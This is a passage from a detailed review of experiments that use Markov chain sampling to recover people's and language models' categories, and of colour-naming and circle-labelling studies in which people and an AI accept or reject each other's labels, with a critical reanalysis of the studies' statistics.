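This belief becomes the Barker rule if the person also picks x₁ with that probability, so that someone who is 75% sure of a picture picks it three times in four. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. In this example, matching would be correct 62.5% of the time, while always picking the likelier picture would be correct 75% of the time. Sanborn and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which proportional choice fitted people's decisions between two stimuli well, but also later work in which motivated participants chose more consistently.

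In this task, r/(1+r) is the only valid rule that depends only on fit. The screen does not show which picture is current, so a person who goes only by fit picks x₁ with probability h(r) and x₂ with probability h(1/r), and the two must sum to 1. Substituting h(1/r) = 1 − h(r) into the balance condition h(r) = r · h(1/r) gives h(r) = r · (1 − h(r)), and the only solution is h(r) = r/(1+r). A listener in the naming game knows which sign is current, so many rules can be valid there.

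### Teaching people a known category

Nobody knows in advance what distribution people's choices should recover for a category like "giraffe", so Sanborn and colleagues taught people new categories with known distributions and checked whether their choices recovered them. The stimuli were drawings of fish that differed only in height. "Ocean" fish were equally likely to have any height between about 2.6 and 5.8 cm, while the heights of "fish farm" fish followed a bell curve.

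Participants first sorted 120 single fish into the two categories, with feedback. They then alternated between blocks of 60 choices and 60 more training trials until they had made 240 choices about which of two fish came from the farm. These choices belonged to three chains, one starting from a small fish, one from a medium fish and one from a large fish. The researchers discarded the first 20 choices in each chain and analysed the remaining 60.

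In the first experiment, the farm fish had a mean height of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm. If the current fish has exactly the mean height and the computer proposes one that is 0.39 cm taller, the taller fish's height has 0.61 times the probability density of the current fish's height under the farm distribution. A person who follows the Barker rule accepts the taller fish 38% of the time.

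| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 40 | 50 |
| People analysed | 34 | 40 |
| Mean height taught | 4.19 cm | 3.66 or 4.72 cm |
| Standard deviation taught | 0.39 cm | 0.13 or 0.31 cm |
| Mean recovered | No significant difference | Close to the mean taught |
| Standard deviation recovered | No significant difference | Tended to be too large |
| Later judgments predicted | 69% | 75% |

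The last row refers to a final block in which participants sorted single fish without feedback. The recovered distributions predicted their answers better than chance (50%). The first experiment used three wordings of the question: which fish came from the farm, which was the better example, and which was more likely to have come from the farm. All three gave similar results. The paper reports 12 people per wording, or 36 in all, but its statistical tests imply 34. Sanborn and Griffiths had published the second experiment in 2007.

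The standard deviation is the more informative test because it depends on how consistently people choose. Raising the likelihood ratio to a power β does not change the centre of a bell curve, but it divides the standard deviation by √β. In the first experiment, an exponent of 2 would have produced a standard deviation of 0.28 cm instead of 0.39 cm, and an exponent of 0.5 would have produced 0.55 cm. The result is therefore evidence against large departures from proportional choice, but with about a dozen people per question, the tests could easily have missed moderate ones.

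In the second experiment, people who had learned a wider category produced more varied fish, but the recovered spread tended to exceed what they had been taught. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen more loosely than the Barker rule, or may have perceived the heights imprecisely and so learned a blurred category. They lean towards blur because the problem appeared only with the narrower categories. Looser choice, modelled as an exponent in the rule, would widen every category by the same proportion, whereas blur has a larger proportional effect on narrow ones. For example, blur of 0.15 cm would increase a spread of 0.39 cm to only 0.42 cm, but a spread of 0.13 cm to 0.20 cm.

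The difference between blurred perception and an exponent matters for joint inference. Blurred perception limits the person's evidence and belongs in their likelihoods. An exponent misstates how much that evidence should count. Their effects could also cancel out, since a person with a blurred category who chooses too consistently could produce the correct spread.

#### People whose chains failed

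In the first experiment, the researchers excluded four people because of a computer error and two because their chains reached the limits of the allowed heights. In the second, they excluded one person who did not finish, one whose chains reached the limits, and eight whose chains never crossed. Chains from different starting points must eventually cross if they are sampling the same distribution, so the researchers took a failure to cross as a sign that the chains had not converged.

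Excluding these people is reasonable when the aim is to study categories, but the results then overstate how closely people in general choose as the theory assumes. Some chains may have failed by chance, and others because the person did not choose that way. An AI system that relies on its user's verdicts would have to work with such people too.

In a pilot version, participants finished all their training before making any choices. One participant's chains converged and then moved up and down together, which suggests that their idea of a farm fish was changing during the test. Alternating the choices with further training seemed to prevent this. People in the naming game usually get no such training, so their likelihoods could drift during the exchange.

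### Familiar categories and overly consistent choices

The exponent can't be determined for categories that people already know, because there is no known spread to compare with. Its value doesn't affect where the peaks are or how the features rank from most to least variable, so Sanborn and colleagues can report those results without knowing it. Other results in their paper, such as how much two animal categories overlap, would change with the exponent.

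Eight participants each spent several sessions choosing between stick-figure animals with nine adjustable features, such as neck length, and made 999 choices for each of four animals. Another 80 people then compared the averages of the sampled figures with averages from a standard task, in which the same eight participants had sorted random figures by animal. Of these raters, 99% chose the sampled average for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats. These results are mostly encouraging, but a recognisable average does not show that the choices sampled the category in the right proportions.

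In a less successful experiment with fruit, the chains had not explored all the shapes and colours that people might accept, even after about 2,000 choices per fruit. Participants accepted only 2.5–15% of the proposals. Red and green apples, for example, may form separate clusters with unconvincing apples in between, so a chain that starts among the red apples rarely reaches the green ones.

### Replacing the choice with a slider

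A choice between two pictures gives the researcher at most one bit of information. The researcher also has to decide how much to alter the picture each time. Small alterations explore slowly, and people reject most large ones. To avoid both problems, Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues gave participants a slider in *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020). The slider changes one feature, such as hue, while the others stay fixed. The participant moves it to where the stimulus fits best, and the next slider controls another feature.

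This is a Gibbs step if the participant's setting is a random draw from the right distribution for that feature. Harrison and colleagues justify this without assuming probability matching. In their model, each slider position i has a true appeal ℓᵢ plus random noise, and the person simply picks the position that seems best at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) and is independent for each position, then

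P(choose i) = exp(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γℓⱼ)

where γ is larger when there is less noise. With only two positions and ℓ equal to log p(x | c), this reduces to the noisy comparison described earlier, which gives the Barker rule with exponent γ.

#### Comparing sliders with choices

Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on eight colour words, including "lavender", "lemon" and "grass". They had 57 people make choices and 53 use sliders. Another 312 used sliders in a version that averaged ten people's settings at each step. Each chain had 30 steps and passed from one participant to the next. A separate group of 322 people then rated from 1 to 4 how well the resulting colours matched the words.

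Colours set with a slider improved faster and got clearly higher ratings than colours produced by choices, and averaging raised the ratings further. The slider method still did better when the researchers accounted for the extra time each setting took. Changing the size of the alterations or the wording of the question did not bring the choice method up to the slider's level, and combining ten people's choices at each step helped only a little.

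High ratings are a doubtful measure of correct sampling. A method that produced the same perfect lemon yellow every time would get the highest ratings, although real lemons vary. Harrison and colleagues recognised this and had people rate 4,000 random colours to see how the ratings were distributed. By eye, the chains based on choices had extra peaks in the wrong places, such as red for grass and blue for lemon. Slow convergence could explain at least part of this, because the fish chains needed about 20 choices to settle with a single feature, and these chains had only 30 for three features.

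In a related experiment, each chain stayed with one person. The 110 participants used sliders to make recorded sentences sound angry, happy or sad. On a four-point scale, 161 listeners rated the results about 0.9 points higher for the intended emotion than for the others. Chains that passed between people gave similar results, so remembering earlier steps probably did not distort the settings much.

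The slider would be hard to use for joint inference because it removes the proposal. In the naming game, the AI's evidence reaches the person only through the signs the AI proposes, so a person who set the answer directly would be sampling only from their own beliefs. Averaging reduces the noise, which helps to find the best example of a colour, but it also pushes the process away from sampling and towards always taking the best option.

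### Language models as the chooser

Researchers have since replaced the person with a language model. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose between colours written as numerical codes. They compared the resulting samples with Harrison and colleagues' human data for six words, using a distance from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximally dissimilar). For four of the six words, repeated choices came closer to the human distributions than three other methods did, but the distances were still between 0.81 and 0.98. Some of that distance may be an artefact of spreading 500 samples over 1,800 colour cells.

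Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, ran the choice method on four newer models that can interpret images. Each time, the model picked which of two generated images, differing in one of ten features, better matched a concept such as "trustworthy" or "expensive". For each of 23 concepts, every model ran ten chains of 2,000 choices. All four models tended to associate glasses with intelligence.

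Cherep and colleagues assume that the models follow the Barker rule. Their only check against familiar answers used one model, Qwen3-VL, whose samples for eight colour words centred on sensible colours. On art images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically accepted 36% of proposals and GPT-5.4 28%, but Qwen3-VL accepted only 8% and Gemini 3 Flash 7%. Chains from the last two often disagreed with each other even after 2,000 choices. Cherep and colleagues suggest that these models may have more decisive preferences. A large exponent would produce the same pattern, so an AI listener could also be too consistent to sample well.

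### One person's beliefs and no partner

The fish experiments make it credible that people can at least approximately meet the balance condition when they judge a simple category they have just learned, provided that the researchers exclude participants whose chains fail. But the chains were designed to recover one person's beliefs, and the computer's proposals contain no evidence about the category. In the three-sign example, this corresponds to an AI that proposes all signs equally often, and the result is the person's own probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

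Errors that do little harm in these experiments can be serious when the proposals carry evidence. Sanborn and colleagues simulated someone who accepts the new item on half the trials regardless of fit and follows the Barker rule on the rest. The peaks of the distribution became broader but stayed roughly in place, so they considered the habit fairly harmless. In the three-sign example, if each sign is proposed equally often, the habit gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29, and B still leads. But if the AI proposes from its own posterior, the probabilities are 0.54, 0.38 and 0.09, and A leads because each unconditional acceptance uses the AI's evidence and ignores the person's.

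The experiments were also unlikely to detect such a habit, because participants saw two unlabelled fish in random positions and, with three chains mixed together, would have had trouble remembering which fish was new. A person judging an AI's suggestion knows which sign is the suggestion and where it came from. They may defer to the AI, distrust it or not want to keep saying no, and none of these reactions could arise with the fish.

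The participants compared two fish under one name, so the name's frequency affected both options equally and they didn't have to ignore it. A listener, however, compares two names for one object, so the names' frequencies can sway the choice. To test whether people ignore frequency, researchers would have to give them signs of unequal frequency and record which proposals they accept.

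## Measuring acceptance between two people

The participants in the fish experiments had no partner whose evidence could matter. Okumura and colleagues (2023) recorded whether people accepted or rejected names that another person proposed, and compared these decisions with the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

### The colour-naming game

The researchers recruited 20 people aged 21 to 59 and formed ten pairs. The partners sat in separate rooms and could communicate only through a game on laptops. Both saw the same 15 colour patches, and each sorted them into categories labelled A to E. They then went through the patches one at a time. One partner proposed one of the letters as a name for the patch, and the other pressed a button to accept or reject it. After deciding, the listener could re-sort the patches. The partners swapped roles and repeated the process until each had judged every patch three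 times, for a total of 45 decisions each.

Every pair played with two sets of patches, for a total of 1,800 decisions. The colours in each set came from three bell-shaped distributions. In the easy set, the two closest centres were six standard deviations apart, so the groups hardly overlapped. In the hard set they were 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a few patches could fall between groups.

The partners were told to work together to classify more accurately, and that sharing names was crucial. Listeners were to accept the partner's name or keep their own, with accuracy in mind. They were not asked for the judgment that the theory requires, though the instructions are a natural way to explain the game. A listener who wants to be accurate has a reason to treat the partner's proposal as testimony, and one who believes sharing names is crucial has a reason to agree.

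### Inferring the likelihood ratio from behaviour

Nobody can observe a listener's likelihoods directly, so Okumura and colleagues inferred them from how each person had sorted and named the patches. They used the Gaussian version of the shared model described earlier. Gibbs sampling produced plausible values for each category's region of colours and for the table linking names to categories, given the person's own categories and names. The likelihood ratio is then

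r = P(listener's category | proposed name) / P(listener's category | current name)

A rough calculation shows what ratios to expect. The researchers gave each of the five categories a prior weight of 0.1, which acts like a tenth of an observation. If n of the N patches with a given name are in a category, the average estimate in the table for that name and category is (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.5).

Suppose a listener calls five patches A, all in one category, and another five B, all in a second category. The probability of the first category is 5.1 / 5.5 = 0.93 under A and 0.1 / 5.5 = 0.02 under B. The ratio for proposing B in place of A for a patch in the first category is therefore about 0.02. With a prior weight of 1 instead of 0.1, it would be 0.17. The researchers chose their settings "in an empirical manner" and do not report how the results change with other settings.

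Because the participants supplied the categories, the ratio does not depend on the colours themselves. A patch on the border between two categories gets the same ratio as a typical member, even though the listener may find a different name much more acceptable for it.

The inferred values of min(1, r) were rarely between 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers found the same gap when they simulated the game with computer agents, and they attribute it to the method rather than the participants. The experiment therefore mostly compares acceptance at two extremes and provides little evidence about the shape of the curve between them. In the three-sign example, a person who holds B judges proposals of A and C at a ratio of 1/3, where there are almost no data.

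### The fitted slope and intercept

The researchers modelled the probability of accepting a proposal as

a × min(1, r) + b

where b is at least 0 and a + b is at most 1. The Metropolis–Hastings rule corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. A person who ignores the ratio has a = 0. The intercept b allows for social influences that the theory leaves out, such as respect for the partner. Maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the values that make the observed decisions most probable, gave these results for all participants together:

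| | a | b | Fitted acceptance at r near 0 | Fitted acceptance at r of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | 0.49 | 0.50 | 50% | 99% |
| Easy set | 0.55 | 0.45 | 45% | 99.5% |
| Both sets | 0.51 | 0.48 | 48% | 99.5% |
| Metropolis–Hastings rule | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

People almost always accepted names with a high ratio, as the rule requires. They also accepted about half of the names they would almost always reject if they followed the rule.

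Participants differed widely. One had slopes of 0.86 and 0.90 in the two sets and intercepts of 0.14 and 0.08, which is fairly close to the rule. Two others accepted everything in the hard set, and seven accepted everything or nearly everything in the easy set. None of the seven had done so in the hard set, so this was not a fixed habit.

Some individual estimates probably rest on very few informative decisions. Three people have values of exactly 0.5000 for both a and b in the easy set. A person who accepted one of only two low-ratio proposals would produce these values. A fitting routine that started at 0.5 might also produce them if the data included no low-ratio proposals, because acceptance at a ratio of 1 determines only the sum of a and b.

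#### Testing against constant acceptance

To find out whether slopes like these could arise by chance, Okumura and colleagues simulated listeners who ignore the ratio. Each simulated listener accepted every proposal with the same probability, set to the acceptance rate in the real data. The researchers fitted the slope *a* to the simulated decisions and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated slopes at least as large as the real one. For all participants together, it was below 0.001 in both sets.

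For individuals, the p-value was below 0.05 for 18 of 20 people in the hard set and 12 of 20 in the easy set. (The paper's text names only six exceptions in the easy set, but its table contains eight.)

An earlier preprint by Okumura and colleagues reported p-values below 0.001 for nearly everyone, including people who accepted everything and therefore had slopes of about zero. The published version corrects this and gives those people a p-value of 1, but it also changes many of the individual slopes, and some of the new ones are impossible. One participant has a = 0.33 and b = 1.00 in the easy set, which would mean an acceptance probability of 1.33. In the preprint, that person's slope is zero, and all the individual values stay within the limit on a + b apart from rounding. The estimates for all participants combined are the same in both versions, so they are a safer basis for further calculation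 than the published individual slopes.

### Proposals of a name already in use

The most serious weakness is that the researchers fitted a and b to all proposals without separating those that matched the listener's current name. For a matching proposal, the ratio is exactly 1, and accepting it changes nothing.

A listener could always accept the name they already use and toss a coin for any other name, without looking at the patch. If nearly all the other names have ratios close to 0, the fit gives a slope and an intercept of about 0.5 each, almost exactly the values for all participants together. The test against constant acceptance would also be significant, because this listener accepts matching names more often than other names. But the coin tosses contain no information about the patch, and in the three-sign example this listener would end up with the AI's own probabilities of 0.6, 0.3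 and 0.1.

The design makes this problem more likely because categories and names used the same five letters, so a person who had put a patch in category A would naturally call it A. When names and categories coincide, almost every proposed name that differs from the person's own has a ratio near 0, and the ratio mainly indicates whether the two names match.

The preprint's individual values are consistent with this explanation. In 34 of the 40 fits (20 people with two sets each), a + b is at least 0.999, so those people accepted practically every proposal with a ratio of 1 or more, as one would expect if most of those proposals matched the listener's current name. However, a different name that fits better also counts as 1, and the rule requires accepting it, so the values don't prove the explanation. The data are public, and a reanalysis without the matching proposals might settle the question.

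### Comparison with four other rules

In a second test, Okumura and colleagues asked whether the Metropolis–Hastings rule predicts people's decisions better than four alternatives. The table below applies each rule to the listener from the earlier calculation, who currently calls a patch A. It also includes the Barker rule, which the researchers did not test. P(new) and P(current) are the probabilities of the listener's category under the proposed and current names.

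| Rule | Probability of accepting | If the proposal is A | If the proposal is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings | min(1, r) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Constant | The person's overall acceptance rate | Same for both | Same for both |
| Numerator | P(new) | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Subtraction | (P(new) − P(current)) / 2 + 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Binary | 0.9 if min(1, r) is above 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
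| Barker (not tested) | r / (1 + r) | 0.5 | 0.02 |

For each rule, the researchers simulated every participant's decisions 100 times and counted how often the simulated decisions matched the real ones. They compared the scores with a rank test at a significance level of 0.001. Over all participants, the Metropolis–Hastings rule scored significantly higher than each of the other four.

Constant acceptance came closest to Metropolis–Hastings. Metropolis–Hastings did significantly better for 14 of the 20 people, constant acceptance did significantly better for four, and the difference was not significant for the other two. In the hard set, Metropolis–Hastings was ahead for 13 people and constant acceptance for six. In the easy set, the numbers were 15 and three.

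The matching proposals affect this comparison too. A person will hardly ever refuse a name they already use, but the subtraction rule predicts that they will refuse it half the time, and the binary rule predicts one refusal in ten. Both rules therefore score lower because of decisions that require no judgment. The coin-tossing listener's decisions would also favour Metropolis–Hastings over constant acceptance, because Metropolis–Hastings predicts all the matching decisions correctly and half of the others.

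The Barker rule would have had the same handicap as the subtraction rule. A fair comparison would have to leave out the matching proposals and use different data. The two valid rules, Metropolis–Hastings and Barker, both predict about 2% acceptance at a ratio of 0.02, and they predict 100% and 98% respectively at a ratio of 50. They differ most when the proposal is a different name that fits equally well, which Metropolis–Hastings always accepts and Barker accepts half the time. The experiment therefore does little to show which rule is closer to human behaviour.

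#### A score that favours extreme predictions

Counting matches with simulated decisions can also give a less accurate rule a higher score. Suppose someone accepts 80% of proposals at random. A rule that correctly gives every proposal an 80% chance of acceptance will match their decisions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A rule that always accepts will match them 80% of the time.

Scoring each rule by how often its predictions match people's decisions helps the Metropolis–Hastings rule where it is most wrong. At a ratio of 0.02, the fitted line gives an acceptance probability of 49%, while the Metropolis–Hastings rule gives 2%. If people do accept 49% of the time, predictions sampled from the line match their decisions 50% of the time. Predictions sampled from the Metropolis–Hastings rule match 51% of the time, even though the rule underestimates acceptance by a factor of about 25. A score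 based on the probability that each rule gives to the actual decisions would penalise this error heavily.

The p-values are a poor guide to the size of the differences. They come from 100 simulated runs per rule, and with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes significant. The paper reports which rule scored higher but not the scores.

### Errors in the inferred ratio

The fitted values could also make people look less sensitive to evidence than they are. Random error in a measurement makes a line fitted to it flatter than the true relationship, which here lowers a and raises b.

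Suppose a listener follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule exactly, and half the proposals have a true ratio of 1 while the other half have a true ratio of 0.02. If the inference assigns the wrong ratio to one proposal in ten of each kind, the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 instead of a = 1 and b = 0.

Random confusion of this kind cannot explain the whole result, because it would also reduce acceptance at high ratios, to 90% in the example, and the fitted figure is above 99%. The errors would have to affect mainly the low ratios, which could happen in two ways. First, a patch near a border gets a ratio close to 0 for a name that the listener may find quite suitable. Second, the letters are arbitrary, so one partner's A can be the other's C at the start. A listener who adopts the partner's letter for a whole group is cooperating sensibly, but the new letter has a ratio near 0 based on the listener's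 own earlier usage. Such errors could account for all of b only if the listener had good reason to accept nearly half of the proposals with low inferred ratios.

Another possible error would instead make the measured sensitivity too high. Listeners could re-sort the patches after each decision, and the paper does not specify whether the ratio uses the categories from before or after re-sorting. If it uses the later ones, a person who accepts B out of politeness and then moves the patch to match would seem to have accepted B because it fitted. The true sensitivity could therefore be higher or lower than 0.51.

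### From acceptance to joint inference

Okumura and colleagues conclude that people's judgments are "to some extent" consistent with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and that people may arrive at shared names through decentralised Bayesian inference. In their earlier preprint, they made the stronger claim that people use the Metropolis–Hastings probability when they communicate.

The results show that acceptance depends on the listener's own view of the object, at least as their existing categories and names express it, but this dependence may be no more than recognising a familiar name. The results are even weaker evidence that the pairs sampled the joint posterior, because the experiment tested only one of the three conditions for the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, the listener's acceptance rule. Speakers could choose names however they liked, and a speaker who always proposed their favourite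 would have distorted the result no matter how well the listener judged.

The researchers also did not compare how often each name was in use with a joint posterior. With only three decisions per patch from each listener, they could not have estimated those frequencies with any precision. The fitted acceptance rule also fails the balance condition. At a ratio of 0.02, people should accept a proposal one fiftieth as often as its reverse, but the fitted values make it about half as often. (A later section calculates what this does to the joint result.)

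Finally, both partners saw the same patches, so a person who sorted the colours well alone already had almost all the evidence the pair could combine. Testing whether an exchange pools evidence requires partners who observe different features of the same object.

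## Measuring acceptance between a person and an AI

Okumura and colleagues tested whether exchanging labels can pool different evidence by pairing people with an AI that received information the people could not see. They also varied how the AI responded when the person proposed a label. They first published the results in June 2025. In October 2026 they published a new version with a different statistical analysis, which did not support one of the original main findings.

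### Ten circles and three kinds of AI

The researchers recruited 90 people through the crowdsourcing platform CrowdWorks and analysed data from 69. Each person worked with the AI on ten images of notched circles from three overlapping categories. Both received the lightness, but only the person saw the size and notch angle, and only the AI received the other two colour values, so neither could sort the circles accurately alone.

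The person and the AI each began by sorting the circles into at most three groups, labelled A, B and C. They then took turns proposing over 20 rounds, with one exchange per circle in each round, for a total of 200 exchanges. If the turns were evenly divided, each person judged about 100 proposals.

The AI chose its own proposals the same way for everyone, but it responded to the person's proposals in one of three ways. It used the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to accept them for 26 of the people analysed, always accepted them for 20, and never accepted them for 23.

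In the table, *sign ARI* measures how well the AI's current labels group the circles into the true categories. *Agreement*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the joint posterior and how often each label was in use during the last five rounds.

| | Metropolis–Hastings AI | Always accepts | Never accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's sign ARI, start | 0.055 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| AI's sign ARI, end | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.404 |
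| AI's agreement with the joint posterior | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.468 |
| Person's ARI, start | 0.438 | 0.394 | 0.344 |
| Person's ARI, end | 0.490 | 0.473 | 0.319 |
| Person's agreement with the joint posterior | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.650 |

The clearest result is that the AI that never accepted had far lower agreement than the AIs that used Metropolis–Hastings (p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰) or always accepted (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶). This is expected, because an AI that rejects everything cannot learn anything about size or angle.

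Most of the rise in sign ARI needed no human input. The AI that rejected every proposal still improved by 0.461, because it kept adjusting its labels to fit its own colour data. The Metropolis–Hastings AI improved by 0.554, only 0.093 more.

The Metropolis–Hastings AI's private categories ended with an ARI of 0.511, and the three conditions did not differ significantly on this measure. Okumura and colleagues conclude that the pair combined its evidence in the shared labels and not in the AI's private categories, as the theory predicts. That would require the labels' ARI of 0.609 to be reliably higher than 0.511, but the researchers tested only for differences between conditions. They also did not test whether scores rose between the start and end of the interaction, so their tests do not support the abstract's claim that pairs with a Metropolis–Hastings AI "significantly improved" their accuracy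 through interaction.

No difference between conditions was significant for the human participants. People with the Metropolis–Hastings AI finished 0.171 ahead of people with the AI that never accepted, but they were 0.094 ahead before the first exchange. People improved most on average with the AI that accepted everything (0.079, compared with 0.052 for those with the Metropolis–Hastings AI).

### Two analyses of the same scores

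The two versions report nearly the same average scores but different p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not really differ. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

| Metropolis–Hastings AI compared with | Measure | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that always accepts | AI's sign ARI | 0.046 | 0.173 |
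| AI that always accepts | AI's agreement | 0.033 | 0.227 |
| AI that never accepts | AI's sign ARI | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| AI that never accepts | AI's agreement | 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| AI that never accepts | Person's ARI | 0.018 | 0.077 |

In June 2025, Okumura and colleagues concluded that the Metropolis–Hastings rule "proved more effective than always accepting or rejecting". They used t-tests, which compare two averages, and did not correct for making several comparisons because, they said, the comparisons with the Metropolis–Hastings group were "pre-specified, confirmatory analyses". In the October 2026 version, they state that they did not preregister the outcomes or designate any comparison as confirmatory.

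The new analysis uses Dunn's test, which compares ranks instead of averages, because the scores have fixed limits and do not follow a bell curve closely. It also uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged.

For agreement, the comparison between the Metropolis–Hastings AI and the always-accepting AI has the largest of the three p-values, so Holm's correction does not change it. The increase from 0.033 to 0.227 comes entirely from the change of test. For sign ARI, either change alone would have made the result non-significant. Holm's correction would raise the p-value from 0.046 to 0.092, and Dunn's test without the correction gives about 0.087.

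Dunn's test ranks all 69 people together. The people whose AI never accepted hold almost all of the 23 lowest ranks for agreement, which increases the overall spread of ranks and makes the difference between the other two groups look smaller. A rank test on those two groups alone would give a p-value of about 0.07, judging from the published statistics. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) criticise a related test because its result for two groups can depend on which other groups are included. They recommend tests that use only the two groups being compared.

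The p-value for agreement ranges from 0.03 to 0.23 depending on the test. The size of the difference is more informative. The 95% confidence interval for the Metropolis–Hastings AI's advantage over the always-accepting AI, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from almost zero to 0.28 for sign ARI and from almost zero to 0.09 for agreement. The data are compatible with a substantial advantage and with practically none. If the true difference in sign ARI is as large as the observed one, a new experiment would need about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

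The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one made in June 2025. An AI that adopts a person's labels gets closer to the joint posterior than one that ignores them, but the results do not show that weighing each label against its own evidence works better than accepting every label. Okumura and colleagues now take a similar view, describing the contribution of the Metropolis–Hastings rule as a mechanism that responds to evidence from both sides, not as better performance than unconditional acceptance. They add that failing to find a difference does not prove the two rules equivalent. Even the advantage in sign ARI over the AI that never accepts is only suggestive, because its p-value rises to 0.075 after correction for all fifteen comparisons. The advantage in agreement over that AI remains clearly significant after the same correction.

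### Why copying may work well here

In simulations such as that of Hagiwara and colleagues, artificial agents that accepted every proposal did much worse than agents that followed the Metropolis–Hastings rule. But in those always-accept simulations, neither agent judged the other's proposals. In the human–AI experiment, only the AI accepted everything, and the person still judged the AI's proposals.

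This could make copying a good strategy, depending on what people propose. The theory assumes that a speaker draws a new sign from its own view of the object. But the participants had a current label for each circle, which they changed when they accepted a proposal, so it was natural to propose that label.

In the three-sign example, suppose the person judges the AI's proposals by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The person's current label then follows the joint posterior, in which B leads. If the person proposes this label and the AI always accepts, the AI's label follows the joint posterior too. But if the AI uses its own colour evidence to decide whether to accept, it counts that evidence twice, because the person's label already reflects it. With one proposal in each direction per round, the AI would hold A 51% of the time and B 47%, so A would wrongly lead.

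Real participants did not follow the rule exactly, and Okumura and colleagues do not report how often people proposed their current label, so the calculation is only a possible explanation for the narrow gap between the two AIs. The researchers treat the always-accepting AI as a stand-in for supervised learning, in which the AI learns from the human's perspective alone. The calculation complicates that interpretation because the person's labels already reflected some of the AI's evidence when the AI copied them.

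### How people judged the AI's proposals

Okumura and colleagues fitted the formula from the colour-naming game, a × min(1, r) + b, to the people's decisions. Across people, the slope a averaged 0.645 (standard deviation 0.300) and the baseline b averaged 0.201 (standard deviation 0.187).

| | a | b | Fitted acceptance at r near 0 | Fitted acceptance at r of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with an AI partner | 0.645 | 0.201 | 20% | 85% |
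| People with a human partner | 0.51 | 0.48 | 48% | 99.5% |
| Metropolis–Hastings rule | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the human–AI experiment, people refused badly fitting labels more often than in the two-person experiment of Okumura and colleagues. They also refused about 15% of the labels that the Metropolis–Hastings rule always accepts. The AI partner may not be the cause of the difference between the experiments, because the images, the number of labels and the instructions also differed. The human–AI figures are averages of individual estimates, whereas the two-person figures come from fitting all decisions together.

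The average person still falls well short of the balance condition. At a ratio of 0.02, the fitted line gives an acceptance probability of 21%, compared with 85% for the reverse proposal. The 21% is about a quarter of the 85%, but the balance condition requires one fiftieth. The average baseline b of 0.2 is too large to be explained by chance variation in which 69 people took part. However, the fitting method somewhat exaggerates this average because an individual's b cannot fall below zero.

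The spread between people matters as much as the average in designing an AI that relies on one user. A person one standard deviation above the average slope has an a of 0.945, close to the rule, while a person one standard deviation below has 0.345.

Okumura and colleagues describe the relationship between the calculated probabilities and people's choices as strong. However, they do not report a test of the slope against constant acceptance or a comparison with other rules, although they included both in the two-person study. They also pool people from all three conditions, so it is unclear whether a or b differed for those whose AI always refused. As before, the fit includes proposals of the label that the person already used.

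The researchers argue that the result adds to the two-person finding because two people might match the theory if their minds work alike, whereas this AI calculated its acceptance probabilities from an explicit model that the person could not inspect. The results suggest that people judge selectively even when their partner is an AI. But the AI used those calculations only when it was the listener, so their exactness is little evidence of whether people follow the same rule when they listen.

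### What the design can and cannot show

The experiment varied the AI's acceptance rule but only observed the human's, so it cannot show what the human's decisions contributed to the joint result. To measure that, researchers could replace some people's decisions with random ones that have the same overall acceptance rate. If the AI's agreement with the joint posterior then fell, the content of the human decisions would have mattered. Okumura and colleagues suggest adding partners with noisy or partly reliable acceptance. They say they chose the extreme cases to represent supervised and unsupervised learning, and that each further condition requires new participants because people's behaviour depends on how the AI responds.

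#### The instructions

The written rules told people to change their categorisation to match a label they accepted if it differed from their own, and to leave their categorisation alone if they rejected the label. In the theory, a listener can adopt a new sign without changing its percept. Under these instructions, accepting a different label also meant changing the categorisation, so a person's ARI could improve simply because they accepted a good label and followed the rules.

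The instructions also explained that the person and the AI each saw only part of the image and that communication was essential for accuracy. This gave people a good reason to treat the AI's proposal as testimony about the colour, which would count the AI's evidence twice. But nobody told them when to accept, so the instructions alone do not explain why acceptance rose with the likelihood ratio.

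#### The people left out

The researchers excluded 21 of the 90 people for inactivity or for not following the instructions, for example by never changing a label. Some of them may have been distracted, but others may have looked at the circles and refused every label that differed from their own. An AI would meet people who judge this way in practice.

The exclusions could also affect the comparison between conditions, because the AI's behaviour may influence whether a person ever changes a label. If the 90 people were split evenly between the three groups, the Metropolis–Hastings group lost 4 people, the always-accepting group 10 and the never-accepting group 7.

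#### An AI that always refuses

People may become annoyed with a partner that rejects everything they propose, or stop trusting it. Okumura and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this effect from the lack of information flowing to the AI. When the AI never accepted, annoyance could have lowered the person's scores and changed the combined estimates of a and b, but it could not have lowered the AI's scores, because the AI used none of its partner's proposals.

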